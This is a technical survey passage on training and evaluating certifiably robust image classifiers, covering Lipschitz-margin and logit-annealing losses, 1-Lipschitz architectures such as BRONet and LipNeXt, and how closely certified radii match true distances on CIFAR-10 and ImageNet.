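Two simpler tests can expose such errors. One is to run the same code on a linear classifier, where the certified radius equals the true distance. For the three-class example at (1, 0), the correct radius is 0.447, so a step of 0.45 straight towards the boundary with class 3 must change the prediction. The code fails if it certifies a radius of 0.45. The other test is to halve the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and double the weights of the next. This leaves the network's function unchanged, so its certified radii should stay the same, even if the rescaling is repeated many times. GloRo's power iteration fails this test.

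## Training for a larger ratio of margin to constant

Ordinary training does not optimize for large certified radii. In the one-dimensional example used to compare local and global constants, the steep lead and the straight line g(x) = x both give the inputs −1 and 1 a margin of 1. The two functions therefore have the same cross-entropy on those inputs, although their global constants certify a radius of 0.05 for the steep lead and 1 for the line.

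Cross-entropy rewards ever larger logits, which also drives up the Lipschitz constant. When Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Such growth would not reduce the certified radius if the margins grew in proportion to the constant, but the loss does not ensure this.

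A 1-Lipschitz architecture limits the Lipschitz constant but does not ensure large margins. Brau and colleagues warn that training such a network without regard to its margins may give certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Both kinds of network therefore need a loss that depends on the radius.

### Making the true class win by more

The four-class example with row distances shows how these losses work. Its logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.1 for "dog", 0.5 for "ship" and −0.8 for "truck", and √2 · L and L_c + L_j both equal 2. Let "cat" be the true class and the target radius ε be 0.5. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.59, so the ordinary cross-entropy is −ln 0.59 = 0.53.

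Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 · L · ε to every logit except the true class's before computing cross-entropy, which has the same effect as subtracting that amount from the true class's logit. Here the amount is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which lowers "cat" to 1.0, below "dog". The probability of "cat" drops to 0.35 and the loss rises to 1.06. The loss is computed as if the image were misclassified because its whole-map radius, 0.9/2 = 0.45, is below the target of 0.5.

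Training can reduce this loss by raising the margin or lowering the Lipschitz constant L. If L falls by 0.1, the handicap shrinks by 0.07, which reduces the loss as much as raising the "cat" logit by 0.07 would. Estimating L during training adds about as much computation as one extra image per batch.

If the target radius ε is too large, training can favor a network that ignores its input. With ε = 2, the handicap is 4 and the loss is 3.66. A network that ignores its input and gives all four classes the same logit has a Lipschitz constant of 0, no handicap and a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when the target radius is extremely large.

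Leino and colleagues instead train with GloRo's extra "cannot certify" output:

max over j ≠ c of F_j(x) + (L_c + L_j) · ε.

In the example, the "cannot certify" logit is 1.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.1, which is higher than the "cat" logit of 2.0. "Cannot certify" is never the correct label in training, so ordinary cross-entropy on the five outputs penalizes both errors and missing certificates. Here the probability of "cat" is 0.36 and the loss is 1.03.

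This loss splits neatly into two parts. If q is the probability of "cannot certify", the loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy plus −ln(1 − q). Here q is 0.40, and the parts are 0.53 and 0.50. Leino and colleagues got better certified accuracy from a variant that gives the two goals separate weights. It adds λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the extra class. Measured from the ordinary outputs to the extended ones, this divergence is exactly −ln(1 − q), so λ = 1 gives back the simple loss and a larger λ puts more weight on certification. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, which would make the divergence infinite.)

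### Maximizing the radius directly

Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius itself into the loss. At most inputs, only the binding class affects the gradient of the exact radius, so they replace the minimum with a smooth version that depends on every rival:

R_t(x) = −(1/t) · ln Σ over j ≠ c of exp(−t · M_j(x) / L_cj).

The example has quotients of 1.42 for "dog", 1.06 for "ship" and 1.57 for "truck". With t = 5, the smoothed radius is 1.02, slightly below the exact value of 1.06. "Ship" gets 80% of the weight in the gradient, "dog" 13% and "truck" 6%.

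The smoothed value never exceeds the exact value, and the gap between them is at most ln(K − 1)/t. With t = 5, this bound is 0.22 for four classes but 1.06 for 200, so problems with many classes need a larger t. The full loss adds a decreasing function of R_t to cross-entropy, but only for correctly classified images.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes neither R_t nor the exact radius, but it changes the Lipschitz-margin loss. The loss falls for images that far exceed the target and rises for images that miss it. The balance between these two groups therefore determines how large the logits become.

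### An offset and a temperature

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the size of the logits is no longer free, so the scale of the loss has to be chosen by hand. Prach and Lampert did this in 2022 with a loss that Brau and colleagues write as

t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m · e_y) / t), y),

where e_y is a vector with a 1 for the true class y and zeros elsewhere. The offset m is a handicap like √2 · L · ε. The temperature t controls how sharply the loss separates images that meet the target from those that don't.

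For two classes with L = 1 and a target radius of 0.2, m is √2 × 0.2 = 0.283. The table shows how much the loss falls per unit of additional margin.

| Margin | Certified radius | Pressure with t = 1 | Pressure with t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.37 | 0.006 |

With t = 1, the loss would still have a substantial gradient for an image with four times the required radius, because all realistic margins lie in the nearly straight part of the logistic curve. With t = 0.1, training concentrates on images that have not reached that radius.

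As t approaches 0, the loss becomes the hinge loss, max(0, m − M), which is zero once the margin M reaches the target m. As t grows, the loss approaches a straight line, and training maximizes the average margin, with errors counted as negative margins. Béthune and colleagues show that this second extreme gives the largest average certified radius, but that its error rate is arbitrarily close to 50% for some pairs of classes that do not overlap. In one of their experiments, each class consisted of a large cluster with 90% of its points and a small one with 10%. Training with a small t fitted both clusters, but training with a large t treated the small cluster as noise.

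Between the extremes, they found a trade-off on CIFAR-10. Changing the temperature of cross-entropy, or the margin of the hinge loss, moved small 1-Lipschitz networks along a curve from high accuracy to high certified accuracy. A well-chosen setting brought a small network to 88.2% accuracy on unaltered validation images. They blame the default temperature of 1, not the architecture, for much of the poor accuracy reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. (Their symbol τ is the inverse of t, so a high τ means a sharp loss.)

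### More rivals, and less pressure on safe images

GloRo's extra logit depends on only one rival class at a time. In the four-class example with ε = 0.5, 84% of the gradient that lowers rival logits falls on "dog", compared with 59% under Lipschitz-margin training. With a thousand classes, another rival may become the closest as soon as training has lowered the logit of the current one.

Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, proposed Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), a loss that handles possible adversarial examples from any class at once. Like Lipschitz-margin training, it raises the logits of all the rival classes before computing cross-entropy, but it adjusts the amounts dynamically. Using this loss with a new residual architecture, LiResNet, they reported the first deterministic robustness guarantees on ImageNet.

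In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) address a different problem: training continues to enlarge margins that are already ample. They mainly criticize certificate regularization, which subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from cross-entropy. The gradient of this term with respect to the margin M has size γ for every correctly classified image, however large its margin, and is zero for misclassified images, so it jumps where the margin crosses zero.

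They argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot enlarge every margin at once. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average margin loss, which rises as the network's Rademacher complexity, its ability to fit random labels, falls. They bound this complexity by the Lipschitz constant times the average length of the inputs, divided by the margin scale. For CIFAR-10 images, whose length is about 29, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin scale of at most 1 give a complexity bound of 29 or more. The lower bound on the loss is then far below zero and doesn't restrict it, so the case for their loss has to rest on the experiments.

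The logit annealing loss keeps the offset ξ and temperature T of Prach and Lampert and adds one factor:

−T · (1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the true class's probability after the offset. As p approaches 1, the new factor approaches 0. With β = 1 and the settings of the two-class example with temperature 0.1, it reduces the loss by 6% at a margin of 0, by 76% at 0.4 and by more than 99% at 0.8.

The intended effect is visible in the certified radii on CIFAR-100.

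| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| With certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

Certificate regularization raised the median partly by stretching the upper tail. Logit annealing raised it further with less spread, so the gain covered more images.

Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet on ImageNet with the EMMA loss. When Lai and colleagues changed only the loss, certified accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points at an L2 radius of 36/255, 1.6 at 72/255 and 1.8 at 108/255, and accuracy on unaltered images rose by 0.5 points. Changes to the architecture then added about 1 point at each radius.

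The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10. In a LiResNet trained with additional synthetic images, the new loss made no difference at a radius of 36/255 and added 1.1 points at 108/255. In the medium-sized BRONet, the paper's own architecture, it added 0.8 points at the smaller radius and subtracted 2.0 at the larger one. The loss seems to help most on harder data sets, where a network cannot give every image a large margin.

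### Can the constant be too small?

In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023), Losch, Stutz and colleagues argue that existing losses force the Lipschitz constant too low. The decision boundary then becomes too smooth to follow the data, which lowers both ordinary and certified accuracy.

They demonstrate this on "two moons", a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The crescents were 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier could certify every point at a radius of 0.15. A seven-layer network trained with GloRo for that radius left some points uncertified, and when it was trained for larger radii, its decision boundary became almost straight. The same architecture trained with their own loss certified every point.

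Their calibrated loss first divides the margin by the network's current constant. For two classes, this gives the certified radius r, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The loss is the cross-entropy of the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − ε)/σ)), where σ = ε / ln((1 − p)/p).

The width σ acts as a temperature measured in input distance. The parameter p ("slack" is the paper's term) sets how lightly the loss penalizes points that miss the target. A small p makes σ small and the loss sharp. The constants listed in the paper fit this formula only with p/2 in place of p. This correction would also explain how the experiments could use p as high as 0.8, where the printed formula gives a negative width. For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the corrected width is 0.094.

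Because the loss divides by the network's Lipschitz constant, the size of that constant hardly matters. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a constant of 709. The "large constant" that Losch and colleagues recommend is 1/σ, the fastest rate at which the score can change after the loss rescales it. For a 1-Lipschitz network with an ordinary loss, the corresponding number is the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference divided by the temperature.

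Béthune and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view, that a 1-Lipschitz constraint does not reduce classification power. Besides their rescaling argument, they prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce any decision boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so it could memorize a very irregular classification.

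The two positions agree more than their wording suggests. Béthune and colleagues write that tuning the temperature is equivalent to tuning the constant, and they too find that too flat a loss causes underfitting. An experiment by Losch and colleagues supports the equivalence between temperature and constant. When they multiplied GloRo's logits by various fixed factors inside the loss, neither the rescaled constant nor the accuracy changed much. GloRo's constant is learned, so training can cancel any fixed factor.

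Losch and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on the two moons dataset, at three depths and with three strengths of certificate regularization, and none certified more than 90% of the points. The networks' logit difference could change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so at 0.15 from the boundary it could reach only 0.3. At the default temperature, that gives a probability of 57% and a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a 50% prediction, so classifying the closest points correctly reduced the loss only slightly. The experiment did not vary the temperature, so it shows a poor match between the loss and the network, not a limit on what 1-Lipschitz functions can represent.

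The CIFAR-10 results support the same conclusion. Each row compares the calibrated loss with the loss previously used for the same architecture, and the arrows go from old to new.

| Network | Constant after rescaling | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F, GloRo | 15.8 → 11.6 | 58.4% → 61.3% | not reported → 27.7% |
| 4C3F, GloRo | 7.4 → 11.6 | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
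| LipConv-20, 1-Lipschitz layers | 5.6 → 14.7 | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| CPL-XL, 1-Lipschitz layers | 1.4 → 11.8 | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% |
| SLL-XL, 1-Lipschitz layers | 6.7 → 10.6 | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% |

Four of the five networks improved. The exception, SLL-XL, was the only one already trained with a loss that used Prach and Lampert's offset and temperature, and Losch and colleagues explain that this loss behaves much like theirs when the Lipschitz constant is fixed. Much of the improvement in the other four therefore seems to come from matching the loss to the scale of the margins.

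A larger rescaled constant does not reliably indicate improvement. The constant rose for SLL-XL without any benefit and fell for 6C2F while certified accuracy went up, although the paper states that the new loss always raised it. The 6C2F baseline comes from Leino and colleagues' paper, and different input scaling may partly explain that exception.

The calibrated loss still leaves a trade-off between accuracy and radius. On 4C3F, raising the slack p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% with a slack of 0.4. Changing p and the target radius ε together sometimes improves both accuracies. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.75 while cutting p from 0.05 to 0.005 increased accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.3 points.

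Researchers still disagree about whether fixed 1-Lipschitz layers make good classifiers harder to find. Béthune and colleagues proved that suitable functions exist, but not that a network of a given size will learn them. On Tiny-ImageNet, Losch and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network with 4.3 million parameters slightly outperformed a 1-Lipschitz network with 39 million, even though the larger network used Prach and Lampert's loss. This suggests that 1-Lipschitz networks need more parameters to perform as well, but the two networks also differed in architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraint.

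## How close certified radii come to the true distance

For most networks, finding the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary takes too much computation, but lower and upper bounds are easier to compute. The certified radius is a lower bound, and the length of any successful adversarial perturbation is an upper bound.

### Bracketing the distance for one input

Fazlyab and colleagues write the true distance D(x) as the solution of an optimization problem:

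D(x) = min over x′ of ‖x′ − x‖, subject to F_c(x′) = max over j ≠ c of F_j(x′).

The condition requires x′ to lie on the boundary of class c. A successful attack ends at a point where another class has caught up, so the straight line from x to that point must meet the boundary. Hence, for any successful change δ,

r(x) ≤ D(x) ≤ ‖δ‖.

If the certified radius is 0.30 and an attack succeeds with a change of length 0.48, the true distance is at most 0.48, so the certified radius is at least 0.30/0.48, or 62.5%, of the true distance. Testing shorter steps in the same direction often lowers this upper limit, although the nearest boundary point may lie in a different direction.

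For ReLU networks and the L-infinity norm, a mixed-integer solver can find D(x) exactly. Fazlyab and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding to do during training, so they maximize the lower bound on D(x) instead.

### The gap at a fixed radius

Researchers more often attack every image at one fixed ε and count how many predictions the attack fails to change. Fazlyab and colleagues reported these figures in 2023 for networks trained with their method.

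| Data set | L2 radius | Correct after the attack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 88.04% | 63.37% | 24.67 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 72.31% | 64.16% | 8.15 points |

As before, an image in the gap may be robust but uncertified, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

The size of the gap is a poor measure of how tight the certificates are. Suppose the certified radius were 70% of the true distance for every image in both data sets. The gap would then contain the images whose true distance lies between ε and ε/0.7, which is 0.141 to 0.202 on CIFAR-10 and 1.58 to 2.26 on MNIST. The MNIST range is 11 times as wide and would probably contain more images. An MNIST image with a certified radius of 1.6 and a true distance of 5 would not be in the gap, even though its certificate is very loose. Measuring tightness requires the ratio of certified radius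 to attack length for each image.

### Every boundary has a function that certifies it exactly

Part of the gap between certified radii and true distances comes from Lipschitz bounds that exceed the smallest valid constant. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) examines what a certificate can achieve with the smallest valid constant.

For any classifier whose logits have a finite Lipschitz constant, there is another function that makes the same predictions everywhere and has a certified radius equal to the true distance D(x) at every input. This function assigns a logit of D(x) to the class predicted at x and a logit of 0 to every other class, so the margin over each rival is D(x). It remains to show that the difference between any two logits changes by no more than the distance the input moves.

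1. Suppose x and x′ have the same predicted class. Going from x to x′ and on to the boundary point nearest x′ is one way to reach the boundary, so D(x) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + D(x′). The winning logit therefore changes by at most ‖x − x′‖.
2. Suppose they have different predicted classes. The straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a, so D(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ and D(x′) ≤ ‖x′ − a‖. The difference between the two classes' logits goes from D(x) to −D(x′), a change of at most ‖x − a‖ + ‖x′ − a‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

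Every pairwise constant is therefore at most 1, and dividing the margin by 1 gives D(x).

Like GloRo's Theorem 3, this result depends on pairwise constants, but it covers the whole input space instead of a finite set of points. It doesn't show that a particular architecture can represent the function or that training will produce it.

### What happens at corners

Networks with ReLU or MinMax activations are usually piecewise linear. Leino proves that such networks cannot always certify their boundaries exactly, even with the smallest Lipschitz constant.

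If a decision boundary has a right-angled corner, the points at distance exactly ε on its outer side form two straight lines joined by a quarter circle. The points with a certified radius of exactly ε are those where the margin equals ε times the Lipschitz constant. In a piecewise-linear network, these points form straight segments, so they can't follow the arc.

The lead max(x₁, x₂) has such a corner at the origin. It is a shifted and mirrored version of the earlier example max(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂). At (0.4, 0.4) the certified radius is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.566, so the point is robust at ε = 0.5 but has no certificate.

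The problem grows with the number of flat faces that meet at the corner. Leino considers n faces at right angles and a cube of side ε just outside the corner. The simple network certifies nothing inside the cube, although only the points within ε of the corner are vulnerable. The formula for the volume of a ball gives the share of the cube that is robust but uncertified.

| Faces meeting at the corner | Robust but uncertified share of the cube |
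|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

The far corner of the cube is √n · ε from the boundary, so with 100 faces a point could be ten times as far away as required and still fail.

Exact local Lipschitz constants don't remove the limit. If the local constant is the same at every point whose true distance is exactly ε, the certified region again has straight edges. If the constant varies among these points, it must do so in jumps, because a piecewise-linear function has only finitely many slopes. The margin is continuous, so just past an increase in the constant, the margin divided by the constant falls below ε while the true distance is still ε.

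A larger network can approximate the arc with many short segments. Leino tested this on two-dimensional points arranged around a right-angled corner, using networks with one hidden layer and GloRo training. Two hidden units can represent a boundary that leaves every point robust, but the trained network needed 200 units to certify nearly all of them.

The smaller networks flattened the corner. Their boundary was easier to certify but fitted the data less well, so some of the harm from the certification method appeared as lower accuracy instead of a gap between certificate and attack. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the method does little harm. Leino cautions that a toy example is hard to extrapolate to real data, but also points out that the training objective encourages rounding off corners only near training images. A test image near another corner may be robust and still lack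 a certificate. As a remedy, Leino proposes developing smooth activation functions that preserve gradient lengths.

### Signed-distance classifiers

With two classes, the sign of g = F₁ − F₂ determines the prediction, and the boundary is where g = 0. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then |g(x)| ≤ D(x). Brau and colleagues describe signed-distance classifiers, which aim to make |g(x)| equal to D(x). These classifiers are defined by a gradient of length exactly 1, whereas an ordinary 1-Lipschitz score has a gradient of length at most 1.

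If an input starts at g(x) = 0.3 and keeps moving directly against the gradient, its score falls by 1 per unit of distance and reaches zero after 0.3 units, so the boundary is at most 0.3 away. The Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.3 away. The distance is therefore exactly 0.3, and the path must be straight. This path is also the smallest successful attack.

The argument holds only for a smooth score. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except on the diagonal, but its certificate is too small near the corner. From (0.5, 0.3), the path runs left to (0.3, 0.3) and then follows the diagonal, where the score falls by only 0.71 per unit. A network with orthogonal weight matrices and MinMax units can compute this function, so preserving gradient lengths does not guarantee an exact certificate.

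Brau and colleagues state the result for a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 in an open region containing the boundary. Near the boundary, such a score equals the signed distance. Farther away, the signed distance itself may not be differentiable. If the boundary is a circle, for instance, all boundary points are equally close to the centre, so the gradient is undefined there.

### Building larger networks with tight bounds

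Recent networks with high certified accuracy rely on orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the L2 length of every vector unchanged. The product of these layers' spectral norms is exactly 1, regardless of the number of layers.

BRONet, the architecture of Lai and colleagues, builds each orthogonal matrix from a smaller matrix V whose entries training can change freely:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. The formula needs no iterative approximation. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately to each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform.

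Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update the orthogonal matrices directly. They turn each gradient step into a skew-symmetric matrix A (one with Aᵀ = −A) and multiply the current weights by the matrix exponential of A, which is orthogonal. For small steps, they replace the exponential with I + A + A²/2. When the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, this approximation stretches any vector by less than one part in a million. These errors add up, so the software resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

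LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

At the end of the network, LipNeXt takes the L2 norm of each channel across all positions. This operation is curved, so LipNeXt is not strictly piecewise linear, and Leino's theorem doesn't directly apply. Lai and colleagues made a similar change to pooling in their ImageNet network and measured its effect separately. It raised certified accuracy by 0.5 points at 36/255 and by 0.1 points at 72/255 and 108/255, so curvature at this one place seems to have made little difference.

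### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lai et al. and Hu et al. reported the CIFAR-10 figures below. AOL and SLL are older 1-Lipschitz designs. The generated images come from diffusion models.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
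| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
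| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

In 2023, Leino put the best deterministic methods at about 60% for the smallest of these radii. Much of the progress since then comes from generated images, which add 7.7 points to BRONet at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. Differences between architectures of similar size are mostly smaller than these gains.

Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowers it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall as they scaled up further, which they attribute to overfitting to a small data set. With generated images, enlarging the model from 256 to 512 million parameters improves every reported accuracy, but accuracy on unaltered images rises by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9.

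On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also test an L2 radius of 1, which is common in research on randomized smoothing. A dash means the comparison gives no figure.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% | – |
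| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| LiResNet, trained for 1 | 51 million | No | 18.8% | – | – | – | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 1 billion | No | 40.2% | – | – | – | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 2 billion | No | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues summarize these results as gains of 3 points at 36/255 and 8 points at a radius of 1. The 3-point gain depends on the baseline, because BRONet with generated images comes within 0.5 points of the largest LipNeXt at 36/255 with about a twenty-third of the parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it might improve with them.

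Even with a billion parameters, LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex arithmetic, which takes more compute.

Hu and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, again at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and accuracy was still rising at the largest width tested. With the width fixed at 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%.

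### How to read such a table

Using a larger denominator to compute radii lowers certified accuracy just as a proportionally larger test radius would. Lai and colleagues divide by √2 · L. Doubling that denominator for the same BRONet would halve every radius, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 would drop from 70.6% to 57.2%, the figure now listed under 72/255. Hu and colleagues instead use the pairwise form, in which the radius is the smallest of several two-class radii, one for each rival class. Before attributing a small difference between two networks to architecture, a reader should check that both were certified in the same way.

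Results also depend on the training radius. The two LipNeXt networks with 2 billion parameters differ in their training settings, including a maximum training radius set to 1.5 times the test radius. Training for a radius of 1 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points, so no single network in the table combines 57.0% accuracy with 22.4% certified accuracy at 1. Prach and Lampert, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), find the same trade-off as Béthune and colleagues by changing a single parameter in the loss. Each row in the table therefore shows only one of the possible trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy.

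The ranking of two models can also depend on the threshold. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger LipNeXt beats AOL by 9.2 points at 36/255, but AOL leads by 5.7 points at 108/255. If misclassified images count as having a radius of 0, interpolating between the columns gives a median radius of about 0.40 for AOL and 0.36 for LipNeXt. AOL classifies fewer images correctly but certifies many of them at larger radii. Plotting certified accuracy against the radius, as Lai and colleagues do for their losses on CIFAR-100, shows such reversals.

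If a paper reports no attack, accuracy on unaltered images still gives an upper limit on the share of predictions that are correct and stable. For the largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, that share lies between 81.7% and 92.7% at radius 36/255, and between 55.8% and 92.7% at 108/255. Running an attack could narrow both ranges without changing the network or its certificates.

### How certified accuracy grows with data

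The data seem to leave room for much better results. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart images of different classes are in standard data sets, and concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to these image classification tasks. However, it measures only the collected images, so it doesn't prove that a perfect classifier exists for every image the same source could produce.

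Learning such a classifier may take an impractical amount of data. Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images. Brau and colleagues put the gain at about 5 percentage points for each doubling.

Prach and Lampert offer an explanation based on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image according to the most similar training examples. When the training set grows to n images, the chance that the newest one is among the closest few to a given test image is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances from n₁ to n₂ is roughly proportional to log(n₂/n₁), so each doubling of the training set adds about the same expected number of closer neighbours. If a closer neighbour also makes a certificate more likely, certified accuracy should rise by a similar amount with each doubling.

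Prach and Lampert estimate the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of directions in which the images effectively vary, at about 28. In 28 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest training image takes about 2²⁸, or 268 million, times as many images. They therefore think that a nearest-neighbour classifier would become very robust with enough data, but that the amount needed is out of reach in practice.

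Generated images have so far brought smaller gains per doubling of the training set, possibly because they add less new information than fresh photographs. Adding 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images amounts to 6.3 doublings. With this addition, BRONet gained 7.7 points at 36/255, or about 1.2 per doubling, and 1.9 points per doubling at 108/255.

Adversarial training, which provides no certificate, also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Bartoldson and co-authors, who used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Their fitted trend levels off near 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.
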